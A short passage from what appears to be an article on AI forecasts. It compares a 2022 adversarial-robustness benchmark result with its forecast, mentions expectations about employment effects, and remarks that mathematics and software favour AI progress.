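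Progress was less surprising in some other areas. One of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's 2021 project tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading changes to pictures, and in 2022 the best score was 66.6 per cent, below the 70.4 per cent forecast. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he judges that they were right. Mathematics therefore looks favourable to AI progress, but so does software, and much of AI research consists of writing software.
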